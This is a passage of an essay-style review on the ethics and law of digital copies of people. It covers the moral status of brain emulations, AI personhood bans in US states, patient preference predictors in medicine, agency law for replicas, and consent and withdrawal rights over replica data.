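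People can easily doubt that a chatbot has feelings, but Emma is an emulation with the causal structure of a human brain, so anyone who thinks her treatment acceptable has to explain why it would be unacceptable for a human. Emulations are also far enough in the future that nobody yet has money at stake in denying their interests. Bradley and Saad then extend the argument to "Antony", an advanced successor of today's AI models that senses, acts, learns as it goes and has several of the features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They do not need to show that either is conscious. They think it reasonable to give at least a 50% probability that Emma has moral interests, and argue that even 1% would make a justification necessary, given how many copies the process would involve and how long each would run.

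Engineers might try to make Emma happy to serve. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious instrument that wants above all to dive into the sun and send back data. It knows why it wants this and approves. Bradley and Saad reply that nobody could build Emma with her values already formed, so she would become content only at the end of the process that needs justifying. They also doubt that creating Sun Probe would be morally acceptable, since a decent creator would leave it free to reconsider its mission, and it might then decline to go.

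The most serious defence of controlling an emulated mind is safety. A reader commenting on Dearnaley's essay suggested that researchers with full access to an emulated brain could probably make it safer than an unfamiliar neural network. The reader conceded that this meant enslaving and experimenting on a humanlike mind, but was willing to accept it if humanity's survival were at stake. Bradley and Saad allow that such reasoning might succeed in principle. They distrust it because people have so often excused atrocities against outsiders this way, and because a company that cites the danger of ruthless rivals helps to create the race it fears. They do not recommend releasing unaligned minds either, and conclude that developers should delay making such systems until they can align them decently. They also tentatively suggest targeted bans on some designs, taxes on mistreatment and legal protections.

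The argument applies unevenly to a copy of one person. Emma is a composite who needs millions of years of shaping before she can think clearly. A faithful emulation of one adult would already have a character, a conscience and an understanding of what a test is. On the first day, its operator could ask whether it would accept a month of unannounced tests and a full account of them afterwards. Employees agree to similar arrangements when their firms send them fake phishing emails. Such consent could excuse much deception and surveillance, provided the copy can say no, but it would do little to excuse deleting the versions that fail or rewriting the values of one that had asked to keep them. A developer who thinks, as Dearnaley does, that ordinary human values are unsafe in a very powerful mind will want to do that rewriting.

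### Votes and rights for duplicates

If every copy is a new person with full claims, an upload who wants to win an election can make a million copies of herself the night before, each with a vote. Human democracies can give everyone both a vote and the freedom to have children because children arrive slowly, need looking after and often disagree with their parents. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that societies could not keep both freedoms for minds that copy as easily as software, and would have to limit either copying or the political weight of copies. They also warn that some digital minds might get far more happiness than a human from the same resources, so a policy of maximising total welfare could give them nearly everything.

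Dearnaley proposes counting the biological person. An upload whose scan destroyed the brain inherits one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. If the upload makes copies, they share what it had. If the scan was harmless, the upload and the living original share these, though Dearnaley leaves open how they should divide them.

The rule works as intended for votes, because nobody gains any by copying themselves, but it has some odd results. A woman who agreed to a harmless scan could be left with half a vote, and anyone who stole the file and ran it many times could reduce her share to almost nothing. Two copies that had lived apart for forty years, in different countries with different politics, would still share one vote.

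The rule is much less plausible for protection from harm. A thousandth of a vote makes sense, but it is hard to say what a thousandth of a right not to be tortured would be. If a thousand copies share one unit of moral worth, an operator who torments one of them does a thousandth of the wrong, although that copy's pain is no weaker because the others exist. Making more copies would also make mistreating each one count for less, which is the opposite of what Hanson's spurs need. Shulman and Bostrom's worry is about power, and a society could address it by dividing votes among the copies of one person while giving every conscious copy the same protection against pain, servitude and deletion. Copying could still exhaust public support such as housing or income as quickly as it could overwhelm an election. The protections would probably have to come with some limit on copying, or a duty to provide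 for each copy before making it.

### What the law says now

An emulation running in the United States today would have no legal claims of its own. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that AI systems are not legal persons under current US law, so they cannot hold rights or owe duties. Corporations can, so legal personhood does not require a mind, but a legislature or court must grant it. Four states have now forbidden granting it to AI, and legislators have introduced bills to forbid it in twelve states since 2022.

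- Idaho acted first, in 2022. The text, which Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023) reproduces, provides that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood", and exempts existing corporations.
- North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reported.
- The Utah Legislature (2024) barred courts, lawmakers and other governmental bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, along with land, bodies of water and atmospheric gases.
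- Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the word "person" in the state's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and "any type of machine".

None of these legislatures seems to have had brain emulation in mind, so how their laws apply to it depends on the wording. Utah's chapter, as listed in Counsel Stack's *Utah Statutes* (2026), defines "land" and "human being" (a member of *Homo sapiens*) but not artificial intelligence. A lawyer in Utah could at least argue that a scanned human mind is not artificial. That argument would not help in Tennessee, because an emulation is plainly a software program.

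Some pending bills go further and declare AI incapable of consciousness. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes such a bill in Ohio and one in Missouri that would make AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law. It objects that none of the laws or bills expires or provides for scientific review, so a legislature would have no scheduled occasion to discover that it was wrong. Supporters mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. That is a sound aim, but it concerns liability for harm that AI does, not harm done to an emulation. Ohio will probably not act soon. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that lawmakers were likely to miss their December deadline. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*,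 reported that a Kentucky representative announced a bill on AI personhood in September.

Opponents have begun to test the bans in court. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), still pending in June 2026, asks a Utah court to find that state's law vague and unconstitutional. There may also be a way round the bans. According to AI Frontiers, the enacted laws do not address whether something that is not a person can run a corporation. If it can, a woman could set up a company before her death to own the computer running her emulation and follow the emulation's instructions. The emulation would then have some practical control over whether it kept running, though no right to it. However, bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would forbid AI to hold corporate office.

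Legislators could also protect emulations without making them legal persons. Cruelty laws protect dogs, which cannot own property or sue. A similar law against tormenting emulations would restrain their operators, but it would not let an emulation refuse work or contest its own deletion.

### Which arguments reach today's replicas

Most of the claims in this section, such as the claim that deleting a replica wrongs it, hold only if the replica is conscious or has moral interests on some other ground. Bradley and Saad mention theories on which desires or agency might be enough. According to The Regulatory Review, no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. That may soon change, since it also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median 25 to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

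Even if the AI model behind a replica did have feelings, those feelings would not clearly belong to a new version of the person it imitates. The general-purpose model behind a replica like those of Park and colleagues may be answering as a thousand other people at the same time. Any claim against mistreatment would more naturally belong to the model, or to each separate run of it. Erasing the woman's file would then be more like ending one of the model's roles than ending a life.

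AI Frontiers warns that if AI systems could vote, one company could create as many voters as it liked. This would be true whether or not the replicas were conscious.

The point about remembered agreements also applies here, in a simpler form. A replica whose file includes the woman's consent form will say that she agreed. If someone asks whether it minds being sold, copied or put to new work, it will answer as she might have. On present evidence, the replica is not someone who can consent, so a company that cites its answer is citing only its own software's prediction of what she would have said.

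## The view that a copy represents the original

On this view, a copy speaks for the person it was made from, as a lawyer or an interpreter might. It is neither that person nor a new person with claims of its own. Others should listen to it only because, and only so far as, it says what the original would say, so its words carry no authority when it gets that wrong. The original overrules the copy whenever they can speak for themselves, and may switch it off at any time without wronging it.

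The view fits replicas better than emulations, because an emulation that can feel would have interests of its own even while acting for the person it represents. A replica can represent someone without having any inner life, so people can use one without first settling what consciousness or identity is. They do have to know whether it predicts that person correctly and whether that person authorised it to speak for them, since neither guarantees the other.

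Medicine has done the most to work out how to handle this, because doctors regularly treat patients who cannot say what they want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to make an important decision when it was due.

### Substituted judgment

When a patient lacks capacity, a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for her. In many countries the surrogate must use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, regardless of what the surrogate prefers or thinks best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a factual question about what the patient would decide now if she could, and a moral claim that the right decision is the one she would make. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

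Substituted judgment is a fallback in the ranking that Funer and Hempeler describe. A patient's own earlier instructions come first, ideally in an advance directive, a document she wrote while she could still decide. If she left none that fits the case, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, working from her values, past choices and remarks. If nobody knows any of these, the surrogate goes by her best interests.

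*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with a typical hard case. S, a married woman of 26, has a cardiac arrest that severely damages her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She wrote no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

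Nobody can check a surrogate's answer against the wishes of someone like S, so researchers test surrogates on people who can still answer. They describe an imaginary illness, ask the person which treatments they would want, and separately ask the surrogate to guess the person's answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report a review of 16 such studies, which compared 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of people. Surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Their accuracy was 79% on questions about the patient's current health but only 58% on questions about dementia, according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than relatives the law would have assigned, and discussing treatment beforehand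 did not improve accuracy.

Even these figures may overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a test in which 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered imaginary strokes, and the surrogates' answers matched the patients' 76.5% of the time. Surrogates were right in 96% of cases when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right slightly more often.

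### From population averages to a model of one patient

A computer could guess what a patient would want if guesses based on people in general are as accurate as a relative's. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if this gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that these scenarios were easier than most, which would explain why surrogates were more accurate than their usual 68%.

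Annette Rid and David Wendler, two bioethicists, developed the idea in 2014 into the Patient Preference Predictor, or PPP. They proposed surveying many people about their backgrounds, their attitudes and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient would probably choose, based on traits such as age, religion and education. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler imagined three ways of using the estimate. Doctors and relatives could treat it as something to discuss, follow it unless the surrogate objected, or follow it unless they had a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

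Critics replied that a PPP would not represent S at all. It might show that most women of her age and background would refuse tube feeding, but S could have her own reasons for wanting it. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, therefore proposed a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, which they call a "digital psychological twin". It would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about one person, such as medical records, emails, social media posts, recorded conversations with doctors and answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses. Its makers could give medical material more weight by training the model on it more often. Ideally the patient would have agreed in advance to the use of her data. If she had not, her surrogate would have to agree.

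The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly she would want it, and how she would want others to reach the decision, for instance how much say her family should have. It would not make the decision. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) hold that relatives and doctors must remain responsible. Families could decline to consult the P4, but if the patient was known to want it used, they should presume in favour of using it.

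### How accurate the predictors are

By April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished testing their own P4, but other teams had tested parts of the idea. Starke and Jox, who had called the proposal overly optimistic, built a predictor with somewhat different machine-learning methods and in 2025 reported a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used a discrete-choice experiment, in which patients repeatedly chose between two cancer treatments that each had some advantage. The treatments differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, effects on health and cost. Given 28 of a patient's answers, OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. With only five answers, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. In a follow-up about kidney transplants, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*,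 its accuracy rose from 75.5% with one earlier answer to 80.0% with five.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. A more basic limitation is that both experiments used synthetic patients, whose answers the researchers generated from patterns in real patients' answers. In the kidney study, each patient was in effect a set of weights for three features of a transplant, which is much easier to model than a real person.

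For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) held workshops in Singapore where 15 adults aged 40 and over trained an AI proxy to decide about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) for them. They told it what mattered to them, such as independence or time with family, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing about what to do. For each scenario, they said whether they would want CPR, and then saw the proxy's recommendation and its reasons. Their feedback went into the proxy's prompt for the next round.

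Participants agreed with the proxy's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%, and NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a project now developing a P4 in Singapore, cites this figure. But in nine of those 65 cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite and then changed their mind. The proxy had matched participants' own first choices in only 56 of 75 cases, about 75%. In those nine cases, the proxy's reasons may have helped participants see what they really wanted, or the proxy may have talked them out of it with a fluent argument. The difference matters for a representative because a proxy can raise its agreement score by persuading people as well as by understanding them.

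These percentages can't be compared directly with the 68% for surrogates, because they come from different questions and different people. A fair test would have a predictor and a surrogate answer the same questions about the same person, and would compare both with a guess at what most people want. Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors against surrogates. They also want to study people close to losing capacity, to see whether predictions from earlier data match what those people say shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards.

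### Why a correct prediction is not a choice

Funer and Hempeler argue that even a P4 that was always right would have less authority than an advance directive. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". When a woman writes "no ventilator" in a directive, her doctors should respect it because she has made a decision, just as they would if she refused in person. If a P4 accurately predicts that she would refuse, they have good evidence about her, but she has not made a decision.

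Earp and colleagues largely accept this. They agree that respecting someone's autonomy takes more than satisfying her preferences, and they rank a P4 below a directive. They defend it for cases where there is no directive, which are most cases. Decades of effort to get people to plan ahead have had limited success, and a review they cite found no evidence that such planning made patients more likely to receive care in line with their goals. Funer and Hempeler would rather use AI to help more people write directives and keep them up to date.

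I think the objection succeeds and changes the view. If a copy had authority just because it said what the original would say, a perfect predictor of the woman would have as much authority as she does. It would not, so the copy's authority must also depend on something she does. She could have the replica draft a directive, then correct and sign it, as two commentators on the P4 suggested. She could also appoint the replica in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed in 2007 that people state in their directives whether they would rather have a surrogate or a predictor decide for them. A doctor who then followed the predictor would be carrying out her choice, even though she never considered the particular treatment.

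Many people might be willing to do this. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people who imagined losing capacity in a car accident. About 79% supported including a predictor in the decision and 15% opposed it. But supporting the idea in a survey is very different from appointing a particular system after seeing how it answers.

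### Whether the system has the patient's reasons

Starke and Jox also argue that respecting a patient means applying her own reasons, which takes the kind of understanding that comes from knowing her. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma is helpful even if nobody knows why he would or wouldn't. They add that a P4 could offer reasons for people to check. For example, it might retrieve a 1990 email in which the patient, John, wrote that a friend's father could no longer communicate after a stroke, and that John himself would never want to be kept alive like that.

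John's family could read the email, but they could not tell whether the prediction depended on it. Marchegiani explains in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) that fine-tuning spreads a person's data through the model's parameters, and that no reliable method can trace an answer to a particular message. A P4 could cite John's email even if its prediction came from what the model had learned about people in general.

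Marchegiani also argues that a P4 is useless regardless of what evidence the patient left behind. In her example, Alice is unconscious after a car crash and will be paralysed if she survives. If Alice messaged a friend last month that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and hooked to a machine, her family should read that message, with its date and context, and does not need a model to paraphrase it. If she never wrote anything relevant, the P4 will still produce an answer, but it will be a guess from population patterns that looks like knowledge of Alice. The problem is even worse when the evidence is mixed. Alice may have repeated her church's teaching on life support for years and only recently confided her doubts to a friend, and a fine-tuned model would tend to repeat the view that appears most often.

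Marchegiani instead proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search Alice's records and show her family what she actually wrote, for and against, with dates and sources. Marchegiani admits this would expose more of Alice's private life than a P4 would. A search for her views on life support could turn up an affair, or the loss of faith she had been hiding from her parents.

The 2026 reply by Earp and colleagues came out a month before Marchegiani's paper and does not answer it, but answers are available. A P4 does not have to be fine-tuned. Sim and colleagues put people's statements into the prompt, as Park and colleagues had done with interviews. Marchegiani objects that years of messages would not fit in a prompt, but a system could retrieve the relevant messages, make a prediction from them, and show the family both the messages and the prediction.

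There is also often evidence that falls short of an explicit statement. Alice may never have mentioned life support but may have twice turned down surgery that would have kept her from climbing. A good friend would infer something from this about Alice herself, and a model might too. Marchegiani could reply that the family should see the evidence and draw the inference themselves, but the 68% figure suggests that relatives are not very good at such inferences. Marchegiani's warning about false confidence still stands, and a P4 would be unsafe to use if it could not decline to answer when it had no relevant evidence.

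The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues, who proposed the P4, chose her values. If a morbid fear of needles had always made her refuse injections, they would not want doctors to withhold an intravenous drug for that reason now. A sensible friend might reason the same way, but it means that someone other than the patient decides which of her wishes express her values and which are only fears. A copy built on this principle could overrule wishes she had stated many times.

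### What families do with the answer

Other critics worry that relatives would find a prediction hard to go against. A daughter who disagreed with the P4 might feel she had to prove that its prediction of her mother's wishes was wrong. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that disagreeing with the P4 could reveal a surrogate's own motives, such as money or an inability to let go. They concede that such a disagreement could also add to the surrogate's stress.

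In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made treatment decisions as surrogates supported using predictors. But they thought that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made, and they feared that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. This fear is reasonable, because a family's right to ignore a prediction protects the family less once the hospital or insurer has seen it too.

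### Agency law for a living person's copy

Outside medicine, most people who want a replica to represent them will be healthy and busy, and may want it to answer clients, book travel or negotiate a price. The law of agency, which governs one person acting for another, puts authorisation ahead of accuracy. In the United States, an agent has actual authority to do something if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to do it. A lawyer who correctly guesses that her client would love a certain house is still not authorised to buy it for him. By the same reasoning, a replica's accuracy would not give it the power to make commitments for anyone.

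An agent can also bind a principal by apparent authority, when the principal has led someone else to believe that the agent may act. Suppose a designer tells her clients that her replica handles her bookings, but privately limits it to jobs under $5,000. If the replica accepts an $8,000 job, a client who did not know about the limit may be able to hold her to the agreement. The client's belief must come from something the designer did, so the replica could not create this authority by claiming to have it.

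She can revoke an agent's authority at any time, though she may owe damages if she had promised not to. Revocation does not immediately end apparent authority, which lasts until the other side can no longer reasonably rely on it. Switching off the replica is therefore not enough if another copy is still running, and she should also tell her clients.

Traditionally, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost capacity, because nobody was left who could supervise or dismiss the agent. An ordinary arrangement would lapse just when a patient needed someone to speak for her. To prevent this, legislatures created the durable power of attorney, which continues after the principal loses capacity and ends at death. Singapore's lasting power of attorney takes effect only once the principal loses capacity. Sim and colleagues explain that even then, doctors there do not have to follow the holder's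 instructions about resuscitation and must consider the patient's best interests.

A replica cannot hold such a power itself. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, says that a computer program cannot legally be an agent and treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, still allows programs to make binding contracts that no human has reviewed. But unlike a human agent, a program cannot owe its user loyalty or be made to pay for exceeding its instructions. The designer would have to rely for both on the company that runs her replica, whose interests may differ from hers. A patient who wants her replica to have a say could give a durable power to someone she trusts and instruct that person to consult it.

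A replica that acts online also needs access to its owner's accounts. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a right for account holders to let an automated proxy use privileges they already have. They define it by four conditions:

- It is revocable, so the user can end the proxy's access.
- It is identity-preserving: the proxy acts as the user's representative and does not become a new owner of the account.
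- It is scope-limited, so the proxy may do nothing the user could not do herself.
- It is mode-specific, which means that it concerns how she exercises a right she has, by hand or through software, and does not give her any new one.

These conditions fit the representation view well, since all of the proxy's permissions come from the user. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that a delegate exercises the principal's entitlement and needs none of its own. American law does not yet accept this for websites, and many sites forbid automated access in their terms of service. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI agent that used customers' Amazon accounts, the court granted a preliminary injunction, which Pattison and colleagues see as a step towards requiring permission from both the user and the platform.

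Zhang and Xu do not think the user's permission should always be enough. In their economic model, if platforms can block any proxy, users and developers invest too little in useful ones, but if users can admit any proxy, other people bear some of the security and privacy risks. They favour certification, under which a platform could not refuse a proxy just because it was automated if it met set standards for safety, auditing and user control.

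Revocability is the hardest of the four conditions to meet if a replica keeps working after its owner falls ill. A woman who has had a severe stroke cannot withdraw her permission, and the replica may go on answering her email and paying her bills in her name. Unless she has named someone who can stop the replica, the condition is not met.

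## The view that a copy is a product made from a person's data and likeness

On this view, a replica is software built from a person's words, voice or appearance. It has no interests of its own and no authority to speak for anyone, so the moral questions are about the people who make and use it. They might copy someone who never agreed, have the copy say things she would be ashamed of, sell it to a stranger, or keep running it after she tells them to stop.

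The view describes today's replicas well. *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025) gives the example of LuFlot, a chatbot based on the writings of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which his students and followers can ask questions. Selling LuFlot to an advertising agency without telling Floridi would wrong him. The view fits a conscious emulation badly, because it would make a person the property of whoever owned the computer.

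A replica also differs from an ordinary database because it keeps producing new statements in a person's manner, on subjects she may never have discussed, whereas a leaked medical record reveals facts that already existed. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that anyone who makes a replica has copied part of the person's self as well as information about her.

Suppose an investment adviser leaves her firm after ten years, and the firm fine-tunes a model on her memos and emails so that her former colleagues can still ask what she would recommend. The firm probably owns the copyright in everything she wrote at work, and the model doesn't use her face or voice. Danaher and Nyholm worry that employers could keep profiting this way from people they have dismissed, without paying or crediting them. They concede that an employer might prefer an AI system designed for the job to a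 copy of one employee with all her flaws. But copying a good adviser may be the quickest way to build a good AI adviser, and in some professions clients pay for a particular person.

### When making a replica is permissible

Danaher and Nyholm propose a test for such cases, the "minimally viable permissibility principle", which they hope people with different moral theories can accept. According to Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, making and using a replica is permissible if five conditions hold: the person has given informed consent, the replica does at least some good, the people who deal with it know what it is, someone has taken appropriate steps against harm, and the situation does not call for the real person.

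To give informed consent, the person must know who is copying her and why. She should be able to try the replica before anyone else does, veto its release, and change her mind later. The makers should ask her again before they alter it or put it to a new use. Danaher and Nyholm consider whether replicas made for private play should be exempt from these requirements, just as a man may pin a picture of his boss to his bedroom door and throw darts at it. They answer that a replica takes far more personal data to make than a picture and would be hard to keep private.

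The good that a replica does can be very small. Someone who builds a replica of herself because she enjoys talking to it in the evening meets the condition. But the benefit must be one that other people could recognise, so the money a fraudster makes from a replica does not count.

People must know that they are dealing with a replica because they might otherwise trust it too much. A patient told that she has cancer will probably take the news more seriously if she thinks her doctor is speaking than if she knows it is software. Danaher and Nyholm extend this condition to the person copied, who might have dementia and be unable to tell the replica from herself.

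Danaher and Nyholm think the condition about harm is the hardest to meet. A biological duplicate of someone would be in one place at a time, and the scientists who made it could keep it behind a locked door. But anyone who gets hold of a replica's files can copy them as easily as a song, and record companies found it almost impossible to stop people from sharing songs. Danaher and Nyholm would usually make whoever has most control over the replica responsible for reducing the risks, though they think the duty should sometimes go to whoever profits most or can best afford it.

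The last condition excludes situations in which the real person ought to be present. It rules out, for example, a busy husband having a replica chat with his wife every evening, because the point of the conversation is that he listens to her himself. Customs differ, though, and may change. Danaher and Nyholm note that hiring mourners showed respect in ancient Rome and still does in Taiwan, whereas many people would think it cold to pay strangers to weep at a parent's funeral.

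Few replicas on general sale would pass all five conditions. People routinely accept software terms without reading them, and Danaher and Nyholm do not think such weak consent should be enough for copying a person. They think the replica of Daniel Dennett passed, but a small research team made it, for uses he had agreed to. A company with a million users would find it much harder to keep that sort of control.

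The principle gives sufficient conditions for a replica to be permissible, so a replica that fails one of them is not necessarily wrong. A replica that meets them all may still be a bad idea. People who disagree about replicas will also disagree about which steps against harm are "appropriate", so the principle is more useful as a checklist than as a way of resolving disputes.

### Whether copies make a person less valuable

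Even an accurate replica that does nothing embarrassing could harm the person it copies, because people value her time partly for its scarcity. *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) summarises an argument by Danaher and Nyholm that distinguishes two kinds of scarcity. Instrumental scarcity is a person's inability to serve many purposes at once. A teacher can tutor one student at nine o'clock, while her replica could tutor thousands. Intrinsic scarcity is the fact that there is only one of her, with one point of view. Replicas reduce instrumental scarcity and so can make her more useful. They leave intrinsic scarcity unchanged, and may even make an hour with the real teacher seem more special. Beyond some number, however, extra replicas could flood the market and add less and less value.

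Voinea and colleagues add that relationships are also scarce, because a person can keep up only so many and has limited time and attention for each. Replicas could increase the number, as when an influencer's followers chat with a copy of her, but they cannot directly make a relationship deeper. In one example, someone lets a replica take over their close friendship with Eve. Neither friend then gets what made the friendship valuable for its own sake, because they no longer share the experience.

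A replica might still help indirectly, by handling routine conversations so that its owner has more time for Eve. Voinea and colleagues also imagine a lonely grandparent abroad who talks to a grandchild's replica between video calls, while the grandchild receives a summary. They think this might be better than some alternatives. But people might not spend the time they save on their friends. An influencer whose replica doubles her income, for example, has a good reason to spend that time recording more material for it.

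Scarcity also gives people a reason to control even accurate copies of themselves. If the investment adviser joins a rival firm, she has to compete with her old employer's replica of her, and the better it predicts her advice, the more business she may lose to it.

### What the consensus paper recommends

In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) try to find a position that people with different moral concerns can share. They recommend treating replicas as tools for specific contexts, not as a general-purpose technology. On this approach, a hospital with a good case for using a patient's replica to predict her treatment choices would need a separate case for letting visitors chat with it.

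The framework has two tiers. The first consists of harm and proportionality, meaning roughly whether the expected benefit justifies the risk. Four values support these in the second tier: permission to use the person's information, transparency, authenticity, and appropriate access to the replica. How much each value counts depends on whether the replica is for medicine, education, remembrance or entertainment.

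This is more flexible than the permissibility principle, though Nyholm helped develop both. Because permission is one value among several, a large benefit at little risk might justify a replica that its subject never approved. That flexibility might help doctors when a patient has lost capacity and left no instructions. It would also benefit the investment firm, which would judge for itself how much harm its replica did if nobody outside the firm reviewed the decision.

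The framework in *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025) came out of an international meeting of experts in Singapore on 4 and 5 September 2025. The preprint's subtitle calls the result "an International Ethical Consensus". The published version, which has 23 authors, describes only a move "towards" one, which seems more accurate. Several contributors had already built or proposed replicas. Eric Schwitzgebel helped make the one of Dennett, and Brian Earp and Sebastian Porsdam Mann helped propose the P4, the model for predicting a patient's wishes. Dennett wanted governments to outlaw "counterfeit people", and a meeting of people who agreed with him would presumably have reached a different consensus.

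### What consent has to cover

Websites usually ask for permission once, with one button. A replica calls for several permissions, because a person could reasonably grant one and refuse the next. If the investment firm had asked its adviser before she left, she would have had at least seven decisions to make:

- Collecting the data: she might hand over her published reports but keep back her emails to colleagues.
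- Building the replica: letting the firm archive her emails does not permit it to train a model that imitates her.
- Each use: she might let new staff practise on the replica but not let clients rely on it.
- Each new output: the replica will say things that she never said. She cannot approve every sentence of a live conversation, but she could rule out some topics, read the logs, and insist on approving anything the firm publishes.
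- Modification: the firm might make the replica keener on risky funds, or move it to a newer model.
- Transfer: if someone buys the firm, the new owner may be a person she would never have worked for. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' data was among the assets for sale.
- Withdrawal: she needs to know whether the firm will then merely stop the replica, or also delete the data and the model and inform everyone who has a copy.

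Even a detailed form is weak evidence of consent if she cannot safely refuse to sign it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually give their employer such consent. A firm that asked in her last week, before paying her bonus, would have a weak case that she consented freely.

### Why withdrawal is hard

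Withdrawal is fairly simple when a replica consists of a general-purpose model and a file about one person. The operator deletes the file and then has to find any backups and old conversation logs.

If the makers trained the model on her data, there may be no such file, because training spreads the data through the model's parameters. The most reliable remedy is to delete the model and retrain it without her data, which may be cheap for a small model but is extremely expensive for a large one.

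Engineers can plan for this by storing one person's fine-tuning in a separate small file, called an adapter, which the general model loads when someone wants to talk to her replica. Deleting the adapter then removes the replica. Engineers can also divide a large body of training data among several smaller models and combine their answers. If someone withdraws, only the model trained on her data has to be retrained. Training the finished model to stop reproducing her material takes less computation, but further training or cleverly worded questions can sometimes bring the material back.

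None of these methods works on copies that others hold. A buyer may be running the replica on its own computers or may have used the replica's answers to train another model, and the person who withdraws may never have heard of that buyer. When a company erases someone's data, the GDPR requires it to notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

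Regulators can make companies delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that these authorities could order a company to erase a model it had unlawfully trained on personal data. It also said that a trained model is not always anonymous, and gave the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to mimic it.

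A company's duties are less clear if the person agreed at first and then changed her mind. The GDPR lets her withdraw consent at any time. The company must then erase her data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it, but its earlier processing remains lawful. China's personal information law specifically covers cases where deletion is technically difficult, and requires the company to stop using the data for anything except storage and security. That is a sensible minimum for replicas, because an operator can stop running one even if nobody yet knows how to remove the person's data from it.

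A company that has paid for a replica may object that an unlimited right to withdraw leaves it with all the risk, and that an actor cannot pull out of a film already in cinemas. This is a fair argument for leaving finished work alone, but not for making new work, because the actor knew what was in the film and nobody knows what users will ask a replica next year. A reasonable compromise would let the company keep what the replica has already produced, perhaps with compensation for its losses, and let the person stop anything further.

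### Other people in the data

The data used to make a replica can include private information about other people. The investment adviser's emails name clients and describe their debts. A woman's life-story interview, like those that Park and colleagues used, might describe her former husband's drinking. Neither the clients nor the husband agreed to this use, and the person being copied cannot agree for them. The woman's replica might repeat what her husband once said in confidence, or invent something about him that she could plausibly have said.

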